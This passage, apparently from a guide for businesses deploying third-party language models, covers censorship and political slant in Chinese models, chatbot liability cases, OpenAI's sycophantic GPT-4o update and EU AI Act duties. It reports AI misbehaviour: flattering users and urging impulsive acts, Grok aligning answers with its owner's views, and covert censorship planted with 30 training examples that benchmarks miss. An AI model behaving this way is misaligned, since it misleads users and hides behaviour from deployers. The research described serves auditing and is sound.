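Restricting the system to reputable sources, as the legal tools and many company assistants do, would have kept the forum out, but it doesn't prevent every error. In the EBU study, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, and told it to use Radio France's own material. Gemini quoted a satirical radio segment, including a lewd joke, as if it were reporting, and attached a link to an unrelated video from The Telegraph. The broadcaster was reputable and the segment was its own, so to avoid the mistake the system would have had to identify the kind of programme it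 was quoting.

A deployer with a small index can label each page in advance as policy, advice, archive or humour, and restrict the retriever to the first two. On the open web nobody has labelled the pages, so the model has to recognise a joke from the text alone, and how well it does that depends on its training.

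## Comparisons of one model across deployments

Companies often build different products on the same model. An auditor who finds a wrong answer in a finished product can't swap the model and ask again, but comparing products that share the model partly makes up for this. If two shops' assistants use the same model and both give a 30-day return period whenever the retriever finds nothing, that figure probably comes from the model's weights. If only one assistant gives that answer, its index or instructions are the more likely source.

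The model is only roughly constant across deployments. A company may train it further before release, which changes the weights, and a hosting service may run a compressed copy or a different version under the same name. Products that search the web can also give the same answer because they retrieved the same page. The best evidence that an answer comes from the weights is that the model gives it with no documents in its context.

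Researchers have mostly used this design on Chinese models and questions about Chinese politics. China's internet regulator tests models for ideological security before companies may offer them to the public, and official positions come in stock phrases that are easy to recognise. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, so anyone can run the models outside the company's own website. Deployers outside China rely on these models a good deal. According to *Guided Intelligence*, a report by the non-profit China Media Project (Colville, Yang and colleagues, 2026), Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 39% of the adapted models created on the model-sharing site Hugging Face in the first half of 2025.

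### Kimi with and without the web

Colville and colleagues asked two versions of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, the same questions. One ran on Hugging Face without internet access, and the other was the chatbot on Kimi's international website, which can search the web.

Without the web, the model repeated official Chinese positions on human rights in Xinjiang, Taiwan's democracy, religious freedom and international relations. The online version gave balanced answers about religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy, using sources such as Human Rights Watch and the US Department of Homeland Security. On some other questions about Xinjiang, Taiwan and China's international reputation, it began to answer from international sources but then stopped, and a refusal replaced the text. A checker probably did the replacing, since Moonshot had registered an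 algorithm with the Chinese regulator in March 2024 that screens for "illegal and harmful information" and blocks responses. Search seems to have brought international sources into the answers, while the checker seems to have removed some of those answers.

When asked for Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the offline model recommended none, while the online version recommended two. In six separate attempts, the online version's first choice was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two Chinese universities. One of the universities has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on international communication, but the researchers found no definite link between the other and the regional government. The same question about Tibet or Taiwan produced several international options. The comparison doesn't establish whether the preference for the tour came from the weights, the search results or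 Moonshot's additions.

The offline model also assumed a country when none was given. When someone asked in English about organising cross-border protests, it answered that such activities in China must comply with national laws and regulations. A deployer in Brazil could correct this embedded assumption with an instruction that names the country, but only after noticing it.

Colville and colleagues think that web access explains most of the difference between the two versions, which is plausible given how documents changed answers in the controlled experiments. But they note that Moonshot also gave the online version additional training and add-ons, so the comparison changed at least two things at once. Anyone with enough hardware could run a cleaner test by comparing the published weights with and without a search tool on the same server. Colville and colleagues also warn that a developer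 who connects the model to other sources may not get the same balance.

A model can be stricter on its company's own website than when run locally. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, tested QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, on 10,030 politically sensitive questions. Run locally, it clearly refused only 13, but it was much stricter on the official website. Testing only the website would therefore overstate how restrictive QwQ's weights are and understate how restrictive Kimi's are.

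### Models that other companies adapted

Few deployers use an open-weight model unchanged, so Colville and colleagues also examined products built by further training Chinese models. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant to develop new models, builds on Qwen2.5. Asked in Japanese about human rights violations in Xinjiang, its model briefly listed the allegations alongside the Chinese government's denials. In one answer it described itself as "developed by Alibaba Cloud" and inclined to support the official position. When a question about a group of disputed islands used only their Japanese name, Senkaku, the model acknowledged Japanese control, but when the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, it answered that the islands had been Chinese since ancient times.

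NurAI, from the Malaysian company Zetrix, builds on DeepSeek V3 and aims to give answers that follow Islamic law. When asked in English about the history of Taiwan "as its own country", it gave balanced information. When the question contained a stray apostrophe ("it's own country"), it answered that Taiwan was an inalienable part of China. In Malay, it combined old and new training in one sentence, presenting support for Taiwan's democracy as contrary to an Islamic perspective that recognises the One-China principle.

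These cases suggest that adaptation can change a model's usual answers while a typo or a place name can still bring out the earlier ones. That would fit the laboratory finding that a model can hold two answers at once and that wording affects which it gives. But chance could produce a contrast like the one with the apostrophe. If NurAI gave the official answer 30% of the time regardless of punctuation, someone who asked each version once would see a balanced answer without the apostrophe and an official one with it in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of attempts. If three attempts at each version all showed that same contrast, chance would be a poor explanation, since the probability would be 0.7³ × 0.3³, or about 0.9%. Colville and colleagues asked a question three times only where they had reasonable doubt about the first answer.

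The slant in NurAI's answers may also have persisted because nobody tried to remove it. DeepSeek's staff helped build NurAI, and a Chinese provincial government has funded a related partnership with Zetrix. Some of the slant may come from source documents. When NurAI answered in Malay and Indonesian about China's human rights reputation, the only visible sources were two Indonesian newspapers that have cooperation agreements with Chinese state media.

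Organizations that adapt a model can add their own slant. A model that a university in the United Arab Emirates built on Qwen2.5 gave the facts about abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen when answering in English, but in Arabic it described the same information as unreliable. Models that Indian companies built on DeepSeek in early 2025 refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Modi's democratic record.

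*Guided Intelligence*, a qualitative study, tested models from ten companies and found none completely free of official Chinese framing. It gives no rates, and deciding whether an answer contains "soft propaganda" (its term for selective emphasis without slogans) takes judgement. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, whose job is to counter foreign influence, paid for the study, but the researchers take responsibility for its conclusions.

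One of Colville and colleagues' techniques provides weaker evidence than it seems to. To expose a Qwen3 model's hidden reasoning, they wrote the start of that reasoning themselves, mentioning "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and beginning a numbered list of rules. The model continued with rules such as keeping the answer positive and avoiding criticism. They read this as evidence of what training had taught the model, but any model that continues text plausibly would probably supply some rules after an opening like that. Trying the same opening with France in place of China would have shown how much the opening contributed.

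### Counting the answers

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The announcement is openly political, and quotes the Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Deployers also can't tell from the ratio alone how often to expect such answers.

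In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the CCP talking points in its question set when answering in Chinese. This was roughly the same as DeepSeek R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. The figure was 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. (These scores aren't comparable with those in the earlier DeepSeek report because CAISI had since expanded its question set.) The low English rate seems slightly at odds with Colville's description of the offline Kimi. Both could be right, since a few questions on the most sensitive subjects will show more official framing than an average over a wide range of talking points. But the low rate suggests that a deployer with English-speaking customers would see such answers less often than one would expect from the transcripts.

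Naseh and colleagues collected questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, removed those that other developers' models flagged as unsafe, and kept the 10,030 that DeepSeek R1 censored. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of these questions and refused the rest, in both cases without the reasoning it normally writes first. Because these questions had been selected for being censored, the researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 generate 30 new ones on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 of the topics.

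DeepSeek V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored only about 13% of the 10,030 questions. This exaggerates the gap between the two models, because the set includes only questions that R1 had censored. Still, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found a difference in the same direction with ten questions about Taiwan's sovereignty. DeepSeek R1 passed none of them in Chinese, and the older DeepSeek Chat passed five. So some of R1's behaviour probably came from later training.

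Work on the models' internal states also points to the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes training the base version of Qwen2.5 to match the internal activity of its instruction-following version on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on China-sensitive ones, which suggests that post-training had changed how the model handles those subjects in particular. The paper notes that this doesn't establish anyone's intent. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies an internal feature linked to alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.

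The most useful result for a builder of retrieval systems is that R1's censorship depended on the task. Naseh and colleagues asked it to summarise or translate English translations of 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and found no censorship. For harmful requests, An and colleagues similarly suspected that a model treats summarising sources as a different, innocent task. Naseh and colleagues didn't test questions accompanied by retrieved passages, which lie somewhere between a bare question and a request for a summary.

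### What refusal counts miss

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Twelve topics (1.9%) got no answer. For four of these, the API returned the error "Content Exists Risk", which evidently came from a filter around the model. For another 72 topics (about 11%), the answer contained none of the topic's keywords, although the model's written reasoning contained at least one. Neither problem occurred with any of the 20 comparison topics.

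A missing keyword is a crude sign of suppression, because an answer can paraphrase the keyword, or include every keyword and still be one-sided. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) therefore had people read 128 Chinese-language answers, 32 from each of four models. They found propaganda framing in 94% of Qwen's answers, which a count of refusals would have missed, and in 78% of DeepSeek-R1's. They also found factual errors in 34% of R1's answers. Another Chinese model, GLM-Z1, answered all 32 questions in English with accurate detail but refused in Chinese when the subject was Tiananmen, censorship or Hong Kong, so a deployer who tested only in English would have missed the refusals.

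### Whether more training removes the answers

Perplexity, an American company that sells an AI search engine, trained R1 further to remove the censorship and published the result. Its model card, *R1 1776*, reports tests on more than 1,000 sensitive examples and no loss of reasoning ability. In an outside check, Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 questions to the new model and found no stock answers or refusals. They report that Perplexity used 40,000 prompts covering about 300 topics, which is far more work than most deployers would do to correct a model's politics.

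R1 1776 no longer avoided the questions, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate. On 600 of the questions, Naseh and colleagues compared its answers with those of the original R1, which they induced to answer by starting its reasoning with the words "Okay, the user is asking". Two OpenAI models judged which answer was more factual. GPT-4.1 chose the original's answer in 58% of cases and o3 in 62.5%. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the Tiananmen protests. Naseh and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival's, used models as judges, and ranked answers without measuring how many were wrong. Their result therefore doesn't show that the training introduced most of the errors.

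The removal may also be fragile. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) tested a version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. The full version resisted censorship, but refusals aligned with CCP positions reappeared in a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Deployers often use quantized copies to save money, so they need to test the exact copy they run.

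Other "uncensored" versions kept the official framing. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) tested such copies of R1 on the researchers' own computers. According to Lingua Sinica's summary of the work, the copies still claimed that Taiwan had been "part of China since ancient times". China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found similar lines in Bespoke-Stratos-32B, a model from a Californian start-up. These findings are consistent with the results for R1 1776, because Perplexity trained that model on the topics themselves. Many uncensored copies are instead made by editing a model to refuse less, which leaves it to answer from what it learned in its original training.

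*Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a 2026 test in which CTGT, a San Francisco company, trained another model on the outputs of DeepSeek V4 Flash. When asked about Uyghur detention camps, DeepSeek claimed there was no evidence of them, whereas the newly trained model described "internment-type facilities". Because the test compared two different models, it does not show how one model's answers vary across deployments.

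CTGT compared the models on 152 pairs of prompts, each matching a Chinese subject with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. Four judge models scored the answers from 0 to 100. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a forum post by CTGT's founder, reports that the teacher's scores on the core political pairs differed by 45 points between Chinese and other subjects. Every student was within one point of the model it had started from.

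The student had started as GPT-OSS-120B, an American model, and the training material was about finance, with nothing on sensitive Chinese subjects. CTGT therefore showed that an American model didn't pick up censorship while learning finance from a Chinese one, not that censorship can be removed from a Chinese model. The result is useful because earlier experiments had found that a student can absorb a teacher's habits from unrelated text, although that effect appeared when teacher and student shared their starting weights, and here they didn't. The test covers only one pairing, and CTGT sells customised models to companies that worry about inherited censorship, although it says those products don't use Chinese models.

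The outcome can be very different when the training material includes the censored subject. Naseh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples plus a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, about 3% of the material, the model censored 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan. Its mathematics and science scores barely fell, so ordinary benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to other sensitive Chinese subjects. By contrast, the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs censored at most 0.3% of the 10,030 questions. A deployer can therefore judge what a derived model has inherited much better from its starting weights and the contents of its training data than from the teacher model's country of origin.

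### Leanings in American and European models

Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, found that Chinese models refuse political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere. But models from other countries have leanings too, and some share this one. Osmonbekov (2026), in the Fortune article *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. A likely cause is that much of the Chinese text models learn from was written under censorship. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, Amazon's Nova was the only non-Chinese model that treated CCP-related prompts very differently from comparison prompts, with a gap of 38 percentage points. The paper suggests training data as a possible reason for this gap too.

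In bias measurements by Kim, Springer and colleagues, the French company Mistral's model leaned about as far to the liberal side on American politics as Meta's Llama models, while Google's Gemma was neutral. A deployer therefore can't infer a model's politics from its country of origin.

Models differ to a comparable degree on foreign policy. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did. The models, including one from Mistral, also often recommended milder action for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. All seven date from 2024, and recommending action in an invented scenario is a different task from writing answers in a product. For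 a company that summarises diplomatic news, though, the choice between two American models could matter as much as the choice between an American and a Chinese one.

### When the model chooses the search

In all these cases, a slant in the weights affected what the model wrote, but a slant can also affect what the model reads. In July 2025, soon after xAI released Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering a controversial question. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this by asking Grok which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject before answering. Willison found nothing in Grok's written instructions that told it to do so. When he asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom Grok supported, he got a very different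 response.

xAI gave an explanation a few days later. Asked what it thought, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, but that it was Grok 4, made by xAI, and it therefore searched for what the company or Musk had said so as to align itself with them. A related fault appeared when users asked for its surname. It had none, so it searched the web and found a viral meme about an offensive name that an earlier Grok had called itself.

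This is the provider's own account, which outsiders couldn't confirm by inspecting the weights, but it fits what Willison saw. The search tool worked and returned real posts, so an answer based on them could have passed any check against its sources. The error was in the query, which followed from the model's assumption about itself.

xAI responded by changing the instructions, which is also what a deployer would have to do. A firmer option is to have ordinary code run the search on the user's question, as in basic retrieval, so that the model has no say in what to look for. Once the model writes its own queries, as most search assistants now let it do, the deployer can still log them and restrict which sources they reach.

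## Incidents, liability and duties when deploying a model built by others

If the shop's assistant tells a customer that she has 30 days to return an item and the shop then rejects her return on day 20, the cost could fall on her, the shop or the company that supplied the model. Records of real incidents show who paid and what the deployer could have noticed beforehand. EU law now sets out some of the duties of deployers and model suppliers.

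### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for the lower fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to a page on the site that ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt booked two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada wouldn't refund the difference.

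*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. An Air Canada employee had already admitted in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

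Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the company was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also argued that the other page gave the correct rule. Rivers answered that customers have no way to know which part of a website is accurate, and shouldn't have to check one part against another. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to 812.02.

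By this reasoning, a link to the shop's current policy wouldn't protect the shop if the answer next to the link gave 30 days. Air Canada already had both texts, so checking the chatbot's answer against the linked page could have caught the contradiction.

The case is weaker evidence about language models. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation was on 11 November 2022, almost three weeks before the release of ChatGPT, so the answer may well have been fixed text written by an employee. The decision also has limited legal weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of legal scholars, called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem only superficially. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, and a better-prepared company might do better. Since no software supplier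 took part in the case, the tribunal didn't consider whether a deployer can recover its losses from one.

### New York City's business chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot generated its answers with Microsoft's Azure AI services. When the city launched it in October 2023, the NYC Mayor's Office, in *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use*, promised business owners "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", which were official sources that the city controlled.

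Reporters tested the chatbot five months later. The Markup's *Businesses Are Being Told to Break the Law* (2026), a reprint of their March 2024 investigation, lists answers that would have led businesses to break the law.

| Question | Chatbot's answer | Actual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Must landlords accept tenants with housing vouchers? | No | Yes, except in some small buildings |
| Can a restaurant refuse cash? | Yes | No, under a city law of 2020 |
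| Can an employer take workers' tips? | Yes | No, though tips can sometimes count towards the minimum wage |
| Can a funeral home conceal its prices? | Yes | No, under a federal rule |

The chatbot once gave a reporter the right answer about vouchers, but when ten staff members each asked the same question, it gave all ten the wrong answer.

The answers about vouchers and cash resemble the shop's 30-day period. No general federal law requires American landlords to accept vouchers or private businesses to accept cash, so a model trained on American text could easily learn "no" as the usual answer and apply it to a city with stricter rules. But the retriever may also have missed the right page, and the reporters couldn't see the retrieved passages or the instructions. The training explanation also doesn't fit the answer about tips, since federal law, too, forbids employers to keep them.

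New York City kept its chatbot online. Offenhartz (2024), in *New York City’s AI chatbot*, quotes a Microsoft spokesperson who said the company was working with city employees to make the outputs accurate and "grounded on the city's official documentation". In the same week, the chatbot answered that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites in it. Los Angeles's chatbots, by contrast, didn't use large language models, and the city closely curated their content.

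New York's main immediate change was a stronger disclaimer telling visitors to double-check answers and not to treat them as legal or professional advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024) reports that when a reporter asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The disclaimer was on the web page, and evidently nothing made the model's answers consistent with it. The disclaimer also left business owners to check answers themselves, which the tribunal in Canada had said customers shouldn't have to do, and the chatbot often gave no links they could use to check.

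### How the city measured its chatbot

Almost two years later, the chatbot was still in testing. The New York City Comptroller, the city's chief auditor, examined it for the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025). When the auditors asked about business waste, the chatbot first replied that it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. Writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could also change the answer. The technology office had itself analysed 48 questions the chatbot should have been able to answer, and found that it had failed to answer 23, including who the mayor was.

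The technology office claimed an accuracy of over 95%. It had divided the number of accurate answers by the number of recorded answers. The auditors divided the same number by the number of questions asked, which gave 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. For example, if users ask 1,000 questions and the system records 900 answers, of which 855 are accurate, accuracy is 95% by the office's method and 85.5% by the auditors'. Both figures are legitimate if clearly labeled, but someone deciding whether to rely on the chatbot needs the auditors' figure.

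User ratings were even harder to interpret. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 users left ratings, 50 of them negative. The auditors reported this as 71% negative, while the technology office put negative feedback at about 2.25% of all responses. The office in effect counted everyone who didn't leave a rating as satisfied. People who rate answers may be unusually annoyed, so the 71% may not represent all users. Having graders check a random sample of answers would give a much better estimate.

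In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said that ending it could save money. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations had cost nearly $600,000, and that the city had taken it down by 4 February. Nobody knows how many businesses acted on its answers. A landlord who turned away a tenant on the chatbot's advice would have broken the law, and the disclaimer on the page would have weakened any complaint against the city.

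### A change the provider made

The shop could also test its assistant thoroughly, only for the assistant's behaviour to change when the provider updates the model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a change. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model much more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

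OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together caused this. One was a new reinforcement learning reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the new rewards weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

The update had looked good in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

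The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. That night OpenAI changed ChatGPT's written instructions, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began to restore the earlier model, which took about a day. Any deployer could have tried new instructions in its own product as a quick fix, but only OpenAI could restore the old weights.

It is less clear which deployers the update reached. OpenAI's account is about ChatGPT, and Willison (2025) describes ChatGPT's model as a custom GPT-4o. A shop that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o through the API may therefore have seen no change. A company whose employees wrote customer emails with ChatGPT would have received the update without notice.

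Such a company probably wouldn't have caught the problem with factual questions like "How long do I have to return shoes?", which give a model little opportunity to flatter. A better test would include customers who are confidently wrong, such as one who writes, "I'm sure I have 30 days, so please confirm," while the context contains the current policy. Suppose the model agrees with 2% of such customers before an update and 10% after it. With 50 test questions, the company would expect one bad answer before and five after, which could easily be chance. With 300 questions, it would expect 6 and 30, which is a clear difference.

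The update was fully in place for only a few days, so a company that ran its tests every Wednesday would have missed it. The company would have had to review samples of real conversations to find the affected answers.

### Model providers and system providers in EU law

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the companies that supply models and those that build systems with them. Its terms differ slightly from the ones used so far. A shop that builds an assistant with someone else's model and puts it into service may itself be the provider of the *system*, and would then have whatever duties the Act sets for that kind of system.

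The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules. Model providers must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they trained the model on. They must also give information to companies that want to build on the model. This information covers the model's capabilities and limitations, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks.

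A deployer may receive less documentation for a free, open-source model, because its provider is exempt from most of the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk. The provider still has to publish the training summary. Any further training by the original provider counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an update like the one to GPT-4o doesn't create a new model in law, but the provider has to keep the documentation current. If a provider doesn't comply, a deployer can complain to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body.

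### When a deployer becomes the model's provider

A company that modifies someone else's model can take on a model provider's duties. The European Commission (2025) considers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether training the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

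The guidelines give a formula for estimating training computation in large models of a common type:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

where P is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. One of their examples has 1.7 billion weights and 36 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.7 × 10²³ operations. Further training of the same model leaves P unchanged, so to exceed a third of that total a company would have to train on more than 12 trillion additional tokens. If the shop trained the model once on a million tokens of its own pages, it would use about one twelve-millionth of the threshold.

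If the original model's training compute is unknown and the company can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify. A company that exceeds the threshold generally has to document only its own modification, but if the original model poses systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for such models.

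Retrieval, instructions, filters and routers almost certainly don't count as training computation. For most models, the guidelines define this as computation that directly contributes to changes in the weights, and placing documents in the context changes no weights. This is an inference from the definition, and the Commission says its approach may change with technology. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes a Commission FAQ in which obligations may also depend on who has operational control of the resulting system. Adding retrieval can still make the shop the provider of a system.

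A company can become a model's provider without modifying the model if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the company builds the model into a system that it offers there. A deployer should therefore check a free model's licence for such an exclusion before using it.

The legal threshold of a third of the original computation has little to do with how much a model's answers change. Naseh and colleagues made a model censor nearly all questions about Taiwan by including only 30 censored answers in a small training set. Training of that size would fall far below the threshold, so the original company would normally remain the model's provider even though someone else had caused the behaviour.

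### Dates and product liability

The EU changed part of the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with a law known as the Digital Omnibus. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems. The Commission's guidelines give the dates for model providers.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers begin |
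| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 9 December 2026 | Member states must have the new Product Liability Directive in national law |
| 2 August 2027 | Models on the market before August 2025 must comply |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already fall under EU safety law |

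The December 2027 date matters to an employer that uses the same model to screen job applicants. A shop's assistant that answers questions about returns is unlikely to be high-risk, but the shop still has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious.

The Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers compensation and treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. If a defective component makes a product defective, the injured person can claim against the manufacturers of both the component and the finished product. A company that supplies a model could therefore be liable alongside the company that built the assistant. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control, so a change like OpenAI's could become relevant.

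The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, so a European customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on national contract, consumer or negligence law. The directive would be more relevant if a health assistant stated the wrong dose and a patient was injured. Even then the outcome would be uncertain, because the preamble excludes information as such from the definition of a product. Courts will have to decide whether a harmful answer is defective software or merely incorrect information.

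### Testing the whole system

Air Canada and New York City both had the correct rules on their own websites, so checking the documents alone wouldn't have been enough. A deployer has to test the finished system with the questions its own customers ask, including misspelled ones and ones its documents don't answer. Official guidance supports this. The New York City Comptroller notes that under the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework, systems should be reliable and consistent across various circumstances.

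The shop should ask each important question more than once. If the assistant answers a question wrongly 20% of the time, asking it once will miss the problem 80% of the time, while asking ten times will miss it about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). The shop should also count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, as shares of all questions asked.

An assistant that answers 100 randomly chosen questions without an error could still have a true error rate of about 3%, since a system with that rate would pass such a test about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). The test also can't reveal errors on subjects nobody thought to include, or show why a wrong answer occurred.

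### Checking the documents and finding the fault

The shop can estimate the share of right contexts, the π of the earlier proofs, by having someone compare a random sample of retrieved passages with the current terms. It should count passages that contain no answer separately. If 270 of 300 passages that contain an answer are right, the estimated share is 90%, give or take about 3.5 percentage points. This check doesn't show whether the model uses the passages correctly, and the estimate goes out of date the next time someone changes a policy without deleting the old page.

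Unlike an outside auditor, a deployer can then change one part at a time. For each wrong answer, the shop can put the correct passage into the context by hand and ask again several times. If the answers are now right, the problem was in the index or the retriever. If they are still wrong, the shop can try a clearer instruction, then another model with the same passage and instruction. If only the second model answers correctly, the cause is probably the first model's weights or an instruction that suits the second model better. If both models fail, the cause may be a badly written passage or an error the models share, and this comparison can't show which.

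### Fixing versions and asking the provider

To avoid unexpected changes in the model, a deployer can choose a dated version, where the provider offers one, instead of a name that always refers to the newest version. It should save its test questions and answers and rerun them before changing versions. One of the teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept older models running for a similar reason. A dated version keeps the model's existing faults. The provider's filters or built-in web search may still change, so the deployer still needs to run occasional tests even when nothing has officially changed. The provider can also withdraw an old version.

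Some problems are easier to ask about than to test for, so a deployer can ask the provider whether it rewards a model for admitting uncertainty, whether user ratings are part of the reward, what tests a release must pass and how much notice customers get of changes. If a vendor won't disclose which model its product uses, the deployer doesn't know whom to ask. In Europe, the documentation duties give these questions some legal support but don't guarantee every answer. The provider may also be unaware of a problem. Before the April 2025 update, OpenAI could have truthfully told a customer that the new model had done well in its tests.

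### Choosing another model

If a model still makes an error when its context contains the right passage and a clear instruction, and another model avoids the error, changing models is probably the best remedy. The deployer could instead train the model further, but with a closed model only if the provider allows it, and the experiments with abstention and censorship show that a small amount of training can have large side effects. If the error affects only a few questions, routing them to fixed answers or to a person is cheaper.

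When the shop switches to a new model, it should rerun all its tests, including the questions the old model answered well, because an instruction that helped the old model may make the new one's answers worse. The new model may handle the 14-day period perfectly and still agree too readily with an angry customer, which the shop will discover only if its tests include such a customer.
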